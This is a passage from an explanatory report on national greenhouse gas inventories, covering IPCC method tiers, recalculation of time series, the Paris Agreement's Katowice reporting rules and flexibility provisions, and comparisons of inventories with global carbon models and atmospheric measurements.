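2. If not, but it has detailed data on its animals and their feed, it uses Tier 2.
3. If it has no such data, and enteric fermentation is a key category in which cattle make up a significant share (as a rule of thumb, at least 25–30%), it should collect the data and use Tier 2.
4. Otherwise it uses Tier 1.

The example country should therefore use Tier 2. But the general decision tree, which applies to all sources, has an exception. If collecting the data would take too many resources away from other key categories, the country may use Tier 1, as long as it documents the reason and gives the source top priority for improvement.

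The guidelines are designed mainly so that a poor country can comply fully with a headcount and a table of default values, while a rich country has to measure its large sources because it cannot plausibly claim to lack resources. The IPCC brochure that presented the guidelines described both kinds of estimate as comparable good practice.

Defaults give governments an uneven incentive to measure. A default is an average, so some countries' cattle emit more than it and others' emit less. A government whose cattle emit less has a reason to pay for measurements, because they will lower its reported total, but if its cattle emit more, measuring them would raise the total. If countries acted only on this incentive, the world total would be too low even if every default were right on average. The key category rule works against this because countries are supposed to measure their large sources whichever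 way the result might go, but the exception for scarce resources can let them delay.

### When the method changes

If the country in the cattle example moves to Tier 2 without recalculating its earlier years, its cattle emissions will appear to fall by 8%. But the new data seldom go back far enough for a simple recalculation, because measurements such as the weight of cows in 1990 can't be made now.

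UN-REDD (2021), a United Nations programme on forests in developing countries, lists four ways to join an old series to a new one:

- *Overlap*: the compiler runs both methods for several years, works out the ratio between them, and scales the older figures by it.
- *Surrogate data*: the compiler estimates the missing years from a related statistic that does go back far enough.
- *Interpolation*: the compiler fills gaps between two known years, for example between forest surveys ten years apart.
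- *Extrapolation*: the compiler extends the trend forwards or backwards to years without data.

The choice between them can change the estimated trend. Suppose that in the base year the dairy cows gave less milk and actually emitted 72 kg of methane each, while the other cattle emitted 47 kg, as they do now. True emissions were then 260,000 tonnes and have since risen 5% to 273,000. With the overlap method, the compiler would multiply the old base-year figure of 296,000 tonnes by 0.92, the ratio of Tier 2 to Tier 1 in recent years, and get 273,000, which shows no rise. With milk yields as surrogate data, the compiler could reconstruct the old emission factor and find the rise. Overlap is sound only when the ratio between the methods has stayed constant, and here the compiler changed methods because it had not.

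Despite these problems, a trend is usually better known than any single year, because an error in the emission factor tends to recur every year and largely cancels when years are compared. Errors in the activity data are more often independent from year to year, and independent errors do not cancel, so the IPCC method for trend uncertainty treats the two kinds of error separately. The IPCC's *Introduction* to its 2000 guidance reported early evidence that the uncertainty in the trend could be as low as a few percent for industrialised countries.

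### Checks, and a second way to count fuel

Quality control is routine checking by the inventory team. Quality assurance is a review by people who did not compile the estimate. For cattle, the team compares each census with earlier ones and looks for unexplained jumps. It also compares its own emission factors with the defaults and must explain any large difference, so the example country would have to justify using 47 kg instead of the default 56 kg. Dong and colleagues want the report to include the animal numbers, the emission factors and their sources, so that an outsider can repeat the calculation.

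Carbon dioxide from fuel has a stronger check, called the *reference approach*. The main estimate adds up the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burn. The reference approach instead uses the national fuel supply, calculated as production plus imports, minus exports and any increase in stocks. It leaves out fuel for international ships and aircraft, and carbon that ends up in products such as plastics and asphalt.

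Suppose the cattle country burns only coal. It mines 5.0 million tonnes, imports 4.4 million, exports 0.8 million and adds 0.2 million to its stocks. That leaves 8.4 million tonnes, or 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at 2.5 tonnes per tonne of coal. The main estimate was 20 million, from 8.0 million tonnes burned. The 5% gap corresponds to 400,000 tonnes of coal that is in the supply figures but that no user reported. Households may have bought it from small dealers, or the import statistics may be wrong. The compiler has to find out which, because only unreported household use would add to the country's emissions.

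The check works because coal is bought and sold, and both sellers and customs officers keep records. But it is not fully independent, because both estimates normally use the same national energy statistics and much the same carbon content, so an error in either can go unnoticed. Methane from cattle is not sold, so it has no such records. The nearest equivalent check is to measure the gas in the atmosphere, which scientists have done on a large scale only in recent years.

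### Who writes the guidelines

The IPCC has a separate body for this, the Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories. IPCC members elect a bureau to lead it, and a small technical support unit handles its daily work from the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies in Hayama, Japan.

Experts first meet to settle the scope of a new methodology report, and the Panel, made up of representatives of the member governments, then approves an outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Task Force's bureau chooses authors from among them, seeking a balance of regions and expertise. The 2006 livestock chapter had main authors from six countries. Its successor, *Emissions from Livestock and Manure Management* (Gavrilova, Leip and colleagues, 2019), had twelve main authors, with Peru, Honduras, Uruguay and Indonesia newly represented. Neither chapter had a main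 author from an African country, even though African governments rely heavily on default values.

The authors draft the report and revise it after comments from experts and governments. The 2006 guidelines drew more than 6,000 comments over two rounds of review, and the Panel accepted the final report in Mauritius in April 2006. Under IPCC procedures, governments *accept* a methodology report as a whole, after agreeing its overview chapter section by section, whereas they *approve* the short summary of a climate assessment line by line. The authors therefore mostly decide the emission factors. Governments influence the report earlier, through the outline, the nominations and the review comments.

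Emission factors go out of date faster than the IPCC can publish reports, so the Task Force also runs an online Emission Factor Database. Researchers submit new factors with their evidence, and an editorial board decides whether to include them. The compiler must still judge whether a factor suits the country. The Task Force also provides free software that does the Tier 1 calculations and many of the Tier 2 ones. For a small inventory office, the software may matter as much as the guidelines, because it saves staff from building hundreds of spreadsheets.

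### The reports of 2013 and 2019

The wetlands chapter of the 2006 guidelines covered little beyond peat extraction and land flooded by reservoirs. The *2013 Wetlands Supplement* filled many of the gaps. Its most important subject is drained peat. Peat is plant matter that has built up under water, where it barely decays. When farmers drain it, air gets in and the peat decomposes, releasing carbon dioxide for decades. Rewetting the land largely stops this but starts some methane production, so a country needs emission factors for both drained and rewetted land to estimate the net effect. The supplement provides these factors and also covers mangroves, salt marshes, seagrass and artificial wetlands that treat sewage. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developed countries had to use the 2006 guidelines for their reports to the UNFCCC but were only encouraged to use the supplement.

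The next report was a general update. According to the IPCC decision that launched the work, the Task Force's bureau held a survey and four expert meetings in 2015 and 2016 and concluded that scientists had published a great deal since 2006, particularly on emission factors. The Panel chose to refine the guidelines and keep their structure. It accepted the *2019 Refinement* in Kyoto in May 2019. Compilers read it alongside the 2006 text, and each passage is marked as new, updated or unchanged.

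For livestock, the Refinement updated the defaults and, in several regions, gave separate values for high-productivity and low-productivity herds. A country with both modern dairies and village cattle can now estimate its emissions more accurately without leaving Tier 1. The Refinement also added methods for sources the 2006 guidelines had missed or barely covered, including some forms of gas extraction and methane from reservoirs. It simplified the formula for the trend assessment and gave more advice on setting up a national inventory office, on surrogate data and on using measurements from individual factories. A new section on verification explained how to compare an inventory with measurements of the atmosphere.

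Under the Paris Agreement, countries can choose whether to use the 2019 Refinement, but those that do must recalculate their past emissions.

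## How the Paris rules made the IPCC Guidelines mandatory, 2015–2018

The parties to the Paris Agreement made the IPCC guidelines mandatory in two stages. The IPCC itself has no power to make governments use them. In 2015 the parties wrote a general duty into the treaty, and in December 2018, at Katowice in Poland, they decided which guidelines that duty referred to.

### The two conditions in Article 13.7(a)

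Article 13.7(a) of the Paris Agreement obliges each party to regularly provide a national inventory report, using methods that the IPCC has accepted and the CMA has agreed on. Neither scientists nor governments alone can therefore decide which methods meet the treaty's terms.

Article 5.2 of the Kyoto Protocol set two similar conditions but tied the second to a single COP session. Article 13.7(a) specifies no session, so the CMA can change the methods whenever its members agree, even partway through countries' target periods.

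A change of method matters more for some targets than for others. If a country has pledged a 10% cut from a base year, it recalculates both years with the new method, and the percentage usually changes little. But if it has pledged to emit no more than 8 million tonnes, a new emission factor that raises its estimate from 7.9 to 8.3 million tonnes means it misses the target, even though its actual emissions are the same.

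### What developing countries might have been allowed to use

Developed countries had little at stake in the choice of guidelines because a 2013 decision, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session*, had already applied the 2006 guidelines to them. Many developing countries still used the 1996 guidelines, and the negotiators had to decide whether to let them continue.

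Gao and Rakestraw, a Chinese and an American official, set out the competing proposals in *Revised additional tool under item 5 of the agenda* (2018), after a session in Bangkok that September. Most of the text was in square brackets, which marked wording that governments had not agreed. Under one proposal, each party "[shall][should]" use either the 2006 guidelines or the most recent ones the CMA had agreed. Another left the wording undecided between "shall" and "may" even for developed countries.

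By October, UNFCCC's *Joint reflections note by the presiding officers* (2018) had narrowed the wording to three options:

- Every party must use the 2006 guidelines, and any later version that the CMA agrees.
- The same rule applies, but developing countries that need flexibility may use the 1996 guidelines with the good practice guidance of 2000 and 2003.
- Developed countries must use the agreed guidelines. Developing countries are encouraged to, and may explain what prevents them.

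Broader options also remained open, such as leaving all countries' existing reporting duties unchanged or writing separate documents for developed and developing countries. The officials chairing the talks suggested a transition period, with help for countries that were switching guidelines.

The parties adopted the first option almost word for word. The second would have let a government keep using the 1996 methods based on its own assessment of its capacity. Another proposal would have limited flexibility to a country's first few reports, but the number of reports had not yet been filled in.

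Poorer countries had to use the same guidelines as everyone else but were allowed to report less thoroughly. They also had six years to prepare, since the first reports were due at the end of 2024. The parties also softened the rule on tiers for all countries. The October draft included an option under which each country "shall" use the recommended tier for its key categories, but under the final text each "should make every effort" to do so.

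### "Shall", "should", "may" and "encouraged"

Differences between these words decide what is law in the Katowice rules, which the UNFCCC calls decision 18/CMA.1. A year after the parties adopted them, Gao and Plume (2019), in *Outlines of the biennial transparency report*, an informal note on the talks that followed, described "shall" as mandatory and "should", "may" and "are encouraged to" as voluntary. These are the main paragraphs on method:

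| Paragraph | What each country shall do | What it should, may or is encouraged to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Use the 2006 guidelines, and any later version or refinement the CMA agrees | Is encouraged to use the 2013 Wetlands Supplement |
| 21 | Use methods from those guidelines | Should make every effort to use the recommended tier for key categories |
| 22 | Explain any national method it uses | May use a national method that suits its circumstances better and is consistent with the guidelines |
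| 23 | Document why it used Tier 1 where the guidelines recommend more | May use Tier 1 if it lacks resources; should give that category priority for improvement |
| 25 | Identify its key categories, by level and by trend | May use a threshold of 85% instead of 95%, if it is a developing country that needs flexibility |
| 29 | Estimate the uncertainty of every source and sink, and of the trend, in numbers | May discuss uncertainty in words, for key categories at least, if it needs flexibility and has no data for a calculation |
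| 31 | Mark each gap in its tables with a code that gives the reason | May leave very small sources unestimated (paragraph 32) |
| 37 | Convert gases with the GWP-100 values of the IPCC's 2013 assessment, or later ones the CMA agrees | May add results in other metrics |

The duty to explain is often stricter than the duty to measure. A country that keeps the default factors for its cattle without explaining why has breached paragraph 23, even if it could have cited a lack of resources.

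The rules on trends are firmer. A country "should" use the same method for every year, but it "shall" recalculate earlier years when it changes a method. Country A in the earlier example, which used its new cattle factor for the final year only, would break this rule. Poor countries are not exempt, although they may report fewer years.

Paragraph 18 is much more lenient than the Kyoto rules, under which Greece lost its trading rights in 2008 because it did not have a working inventory office. Under the Paris rules, a country "should" maintain arrangements for preparing its inventory, but it only has to report on them, for example by naming the body in charge. The rules must also operate in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". If a country's reports keep departing seriously from the rules, the case can come before a committee, but the committee's job is to facilitate implementation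 and promote compliance.

### Gaps, secrets and flexibility

Countries mark gaps in their inventories with one of five codes, including "NO" (not occurring), "NE" (not estimated), "NA" (not applicable) and "IE" (included elsewhere). A country without coal mines enters "NO", and one with abandoned mines that nobody has surveyed enters "NE". "NA" is for an activity that takes place but does not emit the gas in question, and "IE" is for emissions the country has counted under another heading.

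The fifth code, "C", stands for confidential. If a country has only one aluminium smelter, the smelter's competitors might work out its output from the published emissions. Figures for military fuel could be sensitive too. A country may therefore merge such numbers into a larger total. A 2021 UNFCCC decision restates the condition that the country must still tell the expert reviewers its method, assumptions and sources of information, so they can check how it made the estimate.

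The rules limit the use of "NE" because it could be an easy way to leave sources out. A country may skip a source as insignificant only if the source probably emits less than 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. All the sources it skips must together stay below 0.1% of the national total. The cattle country emits 29.9 million tonnes, so its limit for one source is about 15,000 tonnes, equal to the methane from roughly 9,500 of its beef cattle at the default factor. The 500,000-tonne ceiling matters only to countries that emit more than a billion tonnes a year.

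A developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility, and reviewers are not allowed to question its decision. It has to state which provision it is relaxing, what capacity it lacks and when it expects to improve. Since 2021 it can mark the affected cells with a further code, "FX".

Flexibility can remove a lot from an inventory. With an 85% threshold, landfills would no longer be one of the cattle country's key categories by level, leaving only fuel and cattle. A country may also report three gases (carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide) instead of seven. The example country could then leave out refrigerants, which made up almost a quarter of its trend, unless its climate target or a carbon-market activity covered them or it had reported them before. It could also start its yearly series in 2020 instead of 1990, as long as it included the reference year of its target.

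But paragraphs 20 and 37 have no flexibility clause. A government short of staff can estimate fewer things, in less detail, but it has to use the same guidelines and the same GWP-100 values as every other government. This was the main gain of 2018, because the figures in a limited inventory can still be compared with the matching figures in a full one.

### Why an IPCC update binds nobody by itself

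The second half of paragraph 20 also requires each country to use later versions of the IPCC guidelines, but only those the CMA has agreed on.

This second step can take a long time. The first reports under the common rules were due more than 18 years after the IPCC accepted the 2006 guidelines.

The 2019 Refinement came five months after the Katowice decision. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–12 May 2019* (2019), a few delegates objected that it treated gas leaks from oil and gas exploration differently from leaks from coal exploration. The IPCC accepted the report anyway, because it has a procedure for differing views. The CMA works by consensus, so adoption there is harder to secure than acceptance by the IPCC.

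In Glasgow in 2021 the parties noted only that countries may use the Refinement "on a voluntary basis". The Transparency Partnership's *IPCC Releases Update to Its 2006 Guidelines for National GHG Inventories* stresses that the Refinement does not revise or replace the 2006 guidelines. A similar distinction allowed countries to use the "elaboration" of 2000 despite Kyoto's freeze on methods, but this one doesn't exempt the Refinement from paragraph 20, which covers any "version or refinement". The negotiators probably chose that phrase because the IPCC was already drafting the Refinement.

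The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Should I use the new IPCC GHG Inventory Guidelines?* advises compilers to use the Refinement because it is technically better. The institute expects every country to use it eventually, once the CMA agrees to it.

That had probably not happened by the end of the Antalya summit in November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* gives examples of the 36 agreed items, and *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) covers the main decisions. Neither mentions inventory guidelines, though neither is a full list.

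Until the CMA decides, two neighbouring countries with identical herds can use different defaults, one from 2006 and the other from 2019, and both comply with the rules. A government may also be tempted to wait and see which set gives it the lower emissions total. The arrangement has these drawbacks, but it also assures governments that the rules will not change without their consent, which may be why they were willing to accept a mandatory method.

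The same two steps apply to GWP-100. In 2021 the parties specified which table of the 2013 assessment to use and excluded its slightly higher value for methane from fossil sources, so a tonne of methane from a leaking pipeline counts the same as a tonne from a cow.

### What each country still chooses

Countries choose their own targets, and the Katowice rules also let them choose the indicators they use to track progress. Under paragraph 65, each country "shall" identify these indicators, which may be numbers or descriptions. The examples in the rules include net emissions, hectares of reforestation and the share of energy that does not come from fossil fuels.

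Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 30 of them non-fossil, and pledges to raise the non-fossil share to 40%. Ten years later it uses 130 units, 52 of them non-fossil. It has met its target, but its fossil fuel use has grown from 70 units to 78. If the mix of fossil fuels is the same, the emissions from them have also grown by about 11%.

The country reports its success against the indicator it chose, but it must also file an inventory that shows the 11%. The rules connect the two in a few places. The country must update an indicator when it recalculates the inventory data behind it, and explain any inconsistency between the methods it uses for its target and for its inventory. At the end of the period, though, the country itself assesses whether it has met the target.

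Governments have found it much harder to agree on what form targets should take than on how to measure emissions. In Antalya they again failed to agree on guidance about the features of national contributions. Chatterjee and Kung report that the item passes automatically to the next summit, which Hürriyet Daily News says will be in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

### Whether a binding method makes governments do more

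Lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether common rules on measurement lead governments to cut more, or only make it plain when they don't.

The argument for the first view is based on trust. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a brief from an American climate policy institute, says that consistent reports provide the information for the five-yearly stocktake and reinforce ambition, accountability and confidence that every country is making progress. Many governments will bear the cost of cutting emissions only if their competitors do the same, and without common rules they often couldn't tell whether a competitor's reported cut was real or came from a change of emission factor.

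Mandatory reporting can also help domestic policy. A ministry that has never estimated the methane from its country's landfills is unlikely to have a policy on them. Having to list its largest sources every two years helps a government and its critics at home decide which to address first.

However, the rules attach no consequences to poor results, and expert reviewers may not judge whether a country's target is adequate. Accurate reporting might even lead governments that mainly fear embarrassment to promise less or choose a vaguer indicator. A government that promises a 10% cut and achieves 12% looks reliable, while one that promises 30% and achieves 20% has publicly missed its target, though it cut more. In small administrations with few climate officials, reporting also takes time away from policy work.

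The record so far does not show whether the reporting rules have worked. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the Antalya summit never adopted, counts 140 first reports and 112 expert reviews. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) lists 195 parties, so more than a quarter had still not reported almost two years after the deadline, though some of these may report at their own discretion. The draft also credits the parties with lowering expected warming from over 4 °C, on some projections made before the agreement, to about 2.6 °C if they carry out their plans in full. Much of that improvement came before the first common reports were due, and clean technology has become far cheaper, which would have cut emissions under any reporting rules.

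The narrower claim, that common methods expose weak effort, is much easier to defend. The country with the 40% target cannot hide that it is at 11%. But exposure did not make Canada cut its emissions under Kyoto, where the methods were just as binding and the penalties stronger. Canada withdrew from the protocol instead. The inventory rules can probably help governments that already want to act, by showing them whether others are acting too.

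The parties will have more experience to draw on when they review the rules. The 2018 decision asks their scientific and technical advisory body to carry out the first review, and any update, by 2028. C2ES notes that the review is to draw lessons from reporting, expert review and the sessions in which governments consider each other's progress. The October 2018 draft suggested further reviews at regular intervals, perhaps every five years, but the final decision leaves their timing to the CMA. Countries' second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so the reviewers should have two rounds to compare. The review would be a natural occasion to make the 2019 Refinement compulsory, although the CMA could do that at any session.

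## Checks of national inventories against the atmosphere and global models, 2018–2026

Expert reviewers can check whether a national inventory follows the IPCC guidelines, but checking whether its total is close to the country's actual emissions requires estimating them another way. By the time the parties adopted the Katowice rules in 2018, scientists were already doing this with carbon cycle models, satellite maps of forests and measurements of gases in the air. The largest disagreement they found between their estimates and the inventories was over forests, mostly because of a difference in definition.

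### Which trees a country may count

A forest can take up carbon dioxide because people planted it or stopped felling it, because higher levels of carbon dioxide in the air fertilise its growth, or because the weather has been favourable. Grassi, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories*, call these direct human effects, indirect human effects and natural effects. Measuring the same trunks every few years shows how much wood has grown, but not which of the three caused the growth.

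The IPCC guidelines avoid the problem with a proxy. Countries count all the emissions and removals on *managed land* and treat the total as human-caused. Managed land is any land where people intervene for production, ecological or social purposes, so a national park with fire patrols can qualify. Each government draws the boundary itself. Melo, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *The LULUCF Data Hub*, give the share of forest that each country or bloc treats as managed: 99% in the European Union, 97% in the United States, 82% in Russia, 62% in Canada and about half in Brazil, where it includes protected indigenous lands in the Amazon. (LULUCF stands for land use, land-use change and forestry.)

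Global carbon models define land-use emissions much more narrowly than national inventories do. *Global carbon budget 2025* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly account of the world's carbon, estimates these emissions with *bookkeeping models*. These track land that people have cleared, logged or replanted, and apply standard curves for how fast the vegetation regrows and dead wood decays. They include only the direct effects of land use. Separate vegetation models estimate the extra growth caused by a changing atmosphere and climate, which the budget counts as part of the natural land sink.

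A hypothetical forest of 10 million hectares has not been logged for a century, but a fire service protects it. Its trees take up 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year because the concentration in the air has risen. The national inventory records this uptake as a removal. A bookkeeping model records zero, and the 20 million tonnes appear in the natural sink instead. Neither number is wrong, but adding the inventory's removal to the natural sink counts the same uptake twice.

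### Eight billion tonnes

In *Reconciling global-model estimates and country reporting of anthropogenic forest CO2 sinks* (2018), Grassi and others first measured the global difference and put it at about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Later comparisons with more complete national data found a larger difference. In this table, figures are in billions of tonnes a year, and a minus sign means that land removes carbon dioxide from the air.

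| | Period | Sum of inventories | Bookkeeping models | Gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassi and colleagues | 2000–2020 | −1.9 | +4.8 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Melo and colleagues | 2001–2023 | −3.4 | +4.7 | 8.1 | 1.8 |

The gap between national inventories and global models is about a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. It grew between the two studies almost entirely because governments revised their inventories, while the models' estimate barely changed.

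For the adjustment, Grassi and colleagues used 16 vegetation models to calculate that environmental change had caused countries' managed forests to absorb 6.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Adding this to the bookkeeping estimate gives a removal of 1.6 billion tonnes, close to the 1.9 billion in the inventories. The match is good evidence that the definition explains most of the gap, but weaker evidence that the inventories are right, because it depends partly on differences that cancel out. The bookkeeping models generally show more emissions from deforestation than governments report, and the adjusted forests often absorb more than governments report.

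Melo and colleagues repeated the exercise with the first reports under the Paris rules. After adjustment, the models or the satellite estimates still differed from the national inventory by more than 100 million tonnes a year in 19 countries. According to the satellite estimates, which come from Global Forest Watch's maps of tree loss and growth, the world's forests remove a net 5.8 billion tonnes a year, or 3.5 billion when only managed forest is counted. The inventories report 3.2 billion.

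The levels therefore agree well, but the trends do not. Global Forest Watch shows emissions from deforestation rising over the past two decades, whereas the inventories show them stable or slightly falling. This difference matters for pledges to end deforestation, which depend on the trend.

These checks are also less independent than they look. Global Forest Watch combines its satellite maps with the IPCC's default method for forest carbon. The scientists who adjust the models need to know which forests each government counts as managed. Russia and most developing countries supply no usable map, so the scientists treat large undisturbed forests there as unmanaged. By September 2026, two referees had commented on *The LULUCF Data Hub*, but the journal had not yet accepted it.

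### An earlier date for net zero

Most scientific targets for cutting emissions come from models that use the narrow definition, while governments measure their progress with the broad one. Suppose that in some future year human activity, as the models define it, still emits 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If managed forests absorb 2 billion tonnes because of the extra carbon dioxide in the air, the world's inventories add up to zero and governments can announce net zero. If emissions then fell by 0.5 billion tonnes a year, they would take another four years to reach zero in the models. Governments would therefore have to reach zero in their inventories four years before the date the models set for net zero.

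Gidden, Gasser and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks*, calculated this shift for the emission pathways that the IPCC had assessed. They used OSCAR, a simplified model of the carbon cycle, to recalculate the 914 of 1,202 pathways that had enough detail on land use, applying the inventory definition. Net zero came one to five years earlier in pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C, and between one year later and seven years earlier in those for 2 °C. Cuts between 2020 and 2030 had to be 3 to 6 percentage points deeper, and total emissions before net zero had to be 15–18% lower, a reduction that Rural 21 puts at 55 to 95 billion tonnes.

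Gidden and colleagues stress that each pathway leads to the same temperature under either definition, so the five-year difference does not mean countries have less time. The definitions cause a problem only when someone compares a target set under one with progress measured under the other. Grassi and colleagues warn that, without an adjustment, the world's collective progress would look better than it is.

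Forests will also absorb less carbon dioxide if governments cut emissions quickly, because its concentration in the atmosphere will stop rising and trees will lose the boost from it. In the 1.5 °C pathways, the difference between the two definitions shrinks to almost nothing in the 2050s and 2060s. In about a quarter of all the pathways, land becomes a net source of emissions in the inventories by 2100. If a government relies on its forests to balance its remaining fossil emissions, its net total could rise again without any change in policy. These results come from a single model that divides the world into five regions, so they are a poor guide to any one country.

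UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) adds up the emissions of 81 countries from their first reports under the Paris Agreement. Between 2005 and 2021 these emissions rose by 15.6% excluding land and by 12.6% including it, because net removals by land grew from 1.87 to 3.05 billion tonnes. The synthesis attributes this growth to less land clearing, larger forests, fewer fires and government plans against both deforestation and fire. It explains a 9.2% fall in removals between 2020 and 2021 by wetter soils and ageing forests. Weather and the age of trees can evidently change the total considerably in a single year, and the inventory method cannot separate their effects from those of policy.

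IPCC experts and modellers met in July 2024 to discuss the mismatch and broadly agreed that modellers should convert their results to the inventory definition, according to Melo and colleagues. The outline of the next IPCC assessment takes the same approach. Nearly 200 governments can therefore keep their inventory methods, but the modellers' converted results will change whenever a government changes which land it counts as managed.

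### How to get emissions from air

For other gases, scientists can check a report against measurements of the air. The method is called an *atmospheric inversion* because it runs the usual calculation backwards, estimating emissions from concentrations.

At the global scale the arithmetic is short:

emissions = yearly increase in the air + yearly loss from the air

The yearly loss of a gas is the amount in the air divided by the gas's average lifetime there. The atmosphere holds about 5,200 million tonnes of methane with a lifetime of about nine years, so chemical reactions destroy about 580 million tonnes a year. If the amount in the air also rises by 30 million tonnes in a year, total emissions must be about 610 million tonnes. This estimate doesn't use cattle counts or emission factors. But if the lifetime were ten years, the total would be 550 million tonnes, so an error in the estimated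 lifetime can make accurate inventories look wrong.

A national estimate also needs a weather model to calculate where the air at each measuring station has been. Suppose a country reports 300,000 tonnes of methane a year and, based on the weather model, every 100,000 tonnes should raise the concentration at a station downwind by 4 parts per billion. The station should then record 12 parts per billion above the background. If it records 20, that implies emissions of 500,000 tonnes.

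The scientists don't simply adopt 500,000. They combine it with a starting estimate, often called the *prior*, and give the more certain figure more weight:

best estimate = (prior ÷ u₁² + measured ÷ u₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ u₁² + 1 ÷ u₂²)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties of the two figures. If the prior is the reported 300,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 150,000, and the measurement has an uncertainty of 100,000, the best estimate is about 440,000 tonnes. The country has probably reported far too little.

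With fewer stations or a poor weather model, the measurement might be accurate only to within 300,000 tonnes. The same formula then gives 340,000, which is close to the reported figure mainly because the calculation started from it, so the agreement is weak evidence that the inventory is right. Many inversions take their prior from global emission databases that use IPCC default factors, so they can reproduce the inventories' errors where stations are fewest.

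An error of 2 parts per billion in the background concentration would shift the measured figure in the example by 50,000 tonnes. An inversion also detects every source of a gas, natural or human. Wetlands emit methane, and natural soils and the ocean emit more nitrous oxide than people do, so scientists have to subtract natural emissions before comparing the rest with an inventory.

Carbon dioxide is the hardest gas to check in this way, because plants take up and release far more of it each year than people emit. Trade in crops makes the check harder still, because a wheat field can take up carbon dioxide in one country while the people who eat the bread breathe it out in another. In *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022*, Deng and colleagues (2025) convert the inversions' carbon dioxide results into changes in the carbon stored on managed land, so that they can compare them with the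 inventories. For methane and nitrous oxide, they separate human from natural emissions in the inversion results.

*National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2026) updates their earlier work with 30 global inversions that run to 2024 and six more for methane. It also uses the first reports under the Paris Agreement, which gave most developing countries an official yearly series for the first time. Before then, scientists could compare inversions with these countries' official figures for scattered years, but seldom with their trends.

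### Where the air has contradicted the reports

Emissions of fluorinated gases, which industry uses in refrigeration and electrical equipment, are the easiest to check. Most of these gases have almost no natural sources, and some last for centuries, so nearly everything that factories and equipment emit is still in the air a year later. One of them, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. China and India, which make much of that refrigerant, had reported measures that should have almost ended their emissions by 2017. But measurements at stations around the world showed that global emissions reached a record in 2018. Either the factories were not destroying the gas as reported or there were unreported sources, and paper records could not have revealed either.

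The American inventory understated methane from oil and gas because of its emission factors, the typical leak rates that it multiplied by counts of equipment. Researchers who measured the gas at production sites estimated in 2018 that the industry emitted about 60% more than the figure in the government's inventory. A small number of sites with stuck valves or failed tanks emitted a large part of the total, and the typical rates missed most of these emissions.

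Satellites should extend such checks to places without stations. However, clouds block their view, and they measure a whole column of air, in which one country's emissions add only a tiny share of the gas. Deng and colleagues have added carbon dioxide inversions based on satellite data to their comparison. The European Space Agency's *Satellites improve national reporting of greenhouse gases* (2022) describes a planned European mission that would be the first to measure carbon dioxide specifically from human activity. The European Union wants to use the mission as independent evidence of whether its policies work.

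### Defaults and the size of revisions

According to the UNFCCC synthesis of 101 of the first Paris reports, many governments still rely on Tier 1 methods, which use default values, for many categories, mainly because they lack their own emission factors and detailed activity data. Of the 66 developing countries in the synthesis, 47 used at least one of the flexibility provisions. Countries gave no date for improving in nearly half the cases where they used one.

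The IPCC's revisions of its defaults give some idea of how far a default can mislead. When farmers spread nitrogen on a field, microbes turn a little of it into nitrous oxide. The 2006 guidelines put this share at 1% everywhere. The 2019 Refinement, which drew on many more field measurements, offered separate values of 1.6% for synthetic fertiliser in wet climates and 0.5% for all nitrogen in dry ones. A dry country that spreads a million tonnes of nitrogen reports 4.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent with the old default and 2.1 million with the new one. In a wet country that uses only synthetic fertiliser, the same change would raise the figure to 6.7 million. A single emission rate had failed in the same way for India's rice fields in the early 1990s.

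Totals for land have changed greatly as countries have improved their reporting. The database that Grassi's group used in 2018 put the world's land at a net source of 0.1 billion tonnes a year for 2005–2015. The version that Melo and colleagues use shows a net removal of 3.3 billion tonnes a year for the same period. Governments have thus revised their figures for those years by 3.4 billion tonnes a year, almost twice the gap that remains between inventories and models after adjustment.

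Developing countries account for 2.2 billion of that shift. Much of it reflects more countries reporting and more complete reports, rather than better factors. By 2018 only about a quarter of developing countries had filed any of the two-yearly update reports that preceded the Paris system, whereas 80% have now. The remaining gaps tend to be in removals. Peru, Cameroon and Nigeria lack data on how much carbon dioxide their forests take up, and Colombia, Ecuador and Papua New Guinea assume that their primary forests neither gain nor lose carbon. If these countries fill the gaps, the world's reported removals will probably grow again, though the forests may be absorbing no more carbon than before.

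Developed countries' totals had been stable until the latest update, when their reported removals grew by 0.9 billion tonnes a year. Russia contributed most to the increase, mainly because it had new forest survey data. The recalculation is legitimate and probably an improvement, but it lowered Russia's reported net emissions without any cut in its use of fossil fuels.

The database is still missing a lot of data. Melo and colleagues have figures for 185 countries, but only 78 of these come from the Paris reports. They estimated 39% of the data points by interpolating between reported years or extrapolating beyond them. China, whose land is among the largest net sinks, reported figures only for 2005, 2020 and 2021. Scientists also revise the models. A referee of *Global Carbon Budget 2025* pointed out several changes of method since the previous edition and noticeable changes in the results,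 so a narrower gap in some future year could come from changes to either the inventories or the models.

### Whether to make the checks compulsory

Britain, Switzerland and Australia publish emissions estimates based on air measurements alongside their inventories. All three use long-running, well-placed stations. Britain uses one at Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland, where the prevailing wind comes off the Atlantic and gives a clean background. Switzerland has one on the Jungfraujoch, high in the Alps, and Australia has one at Cape Grim in Tasmania.

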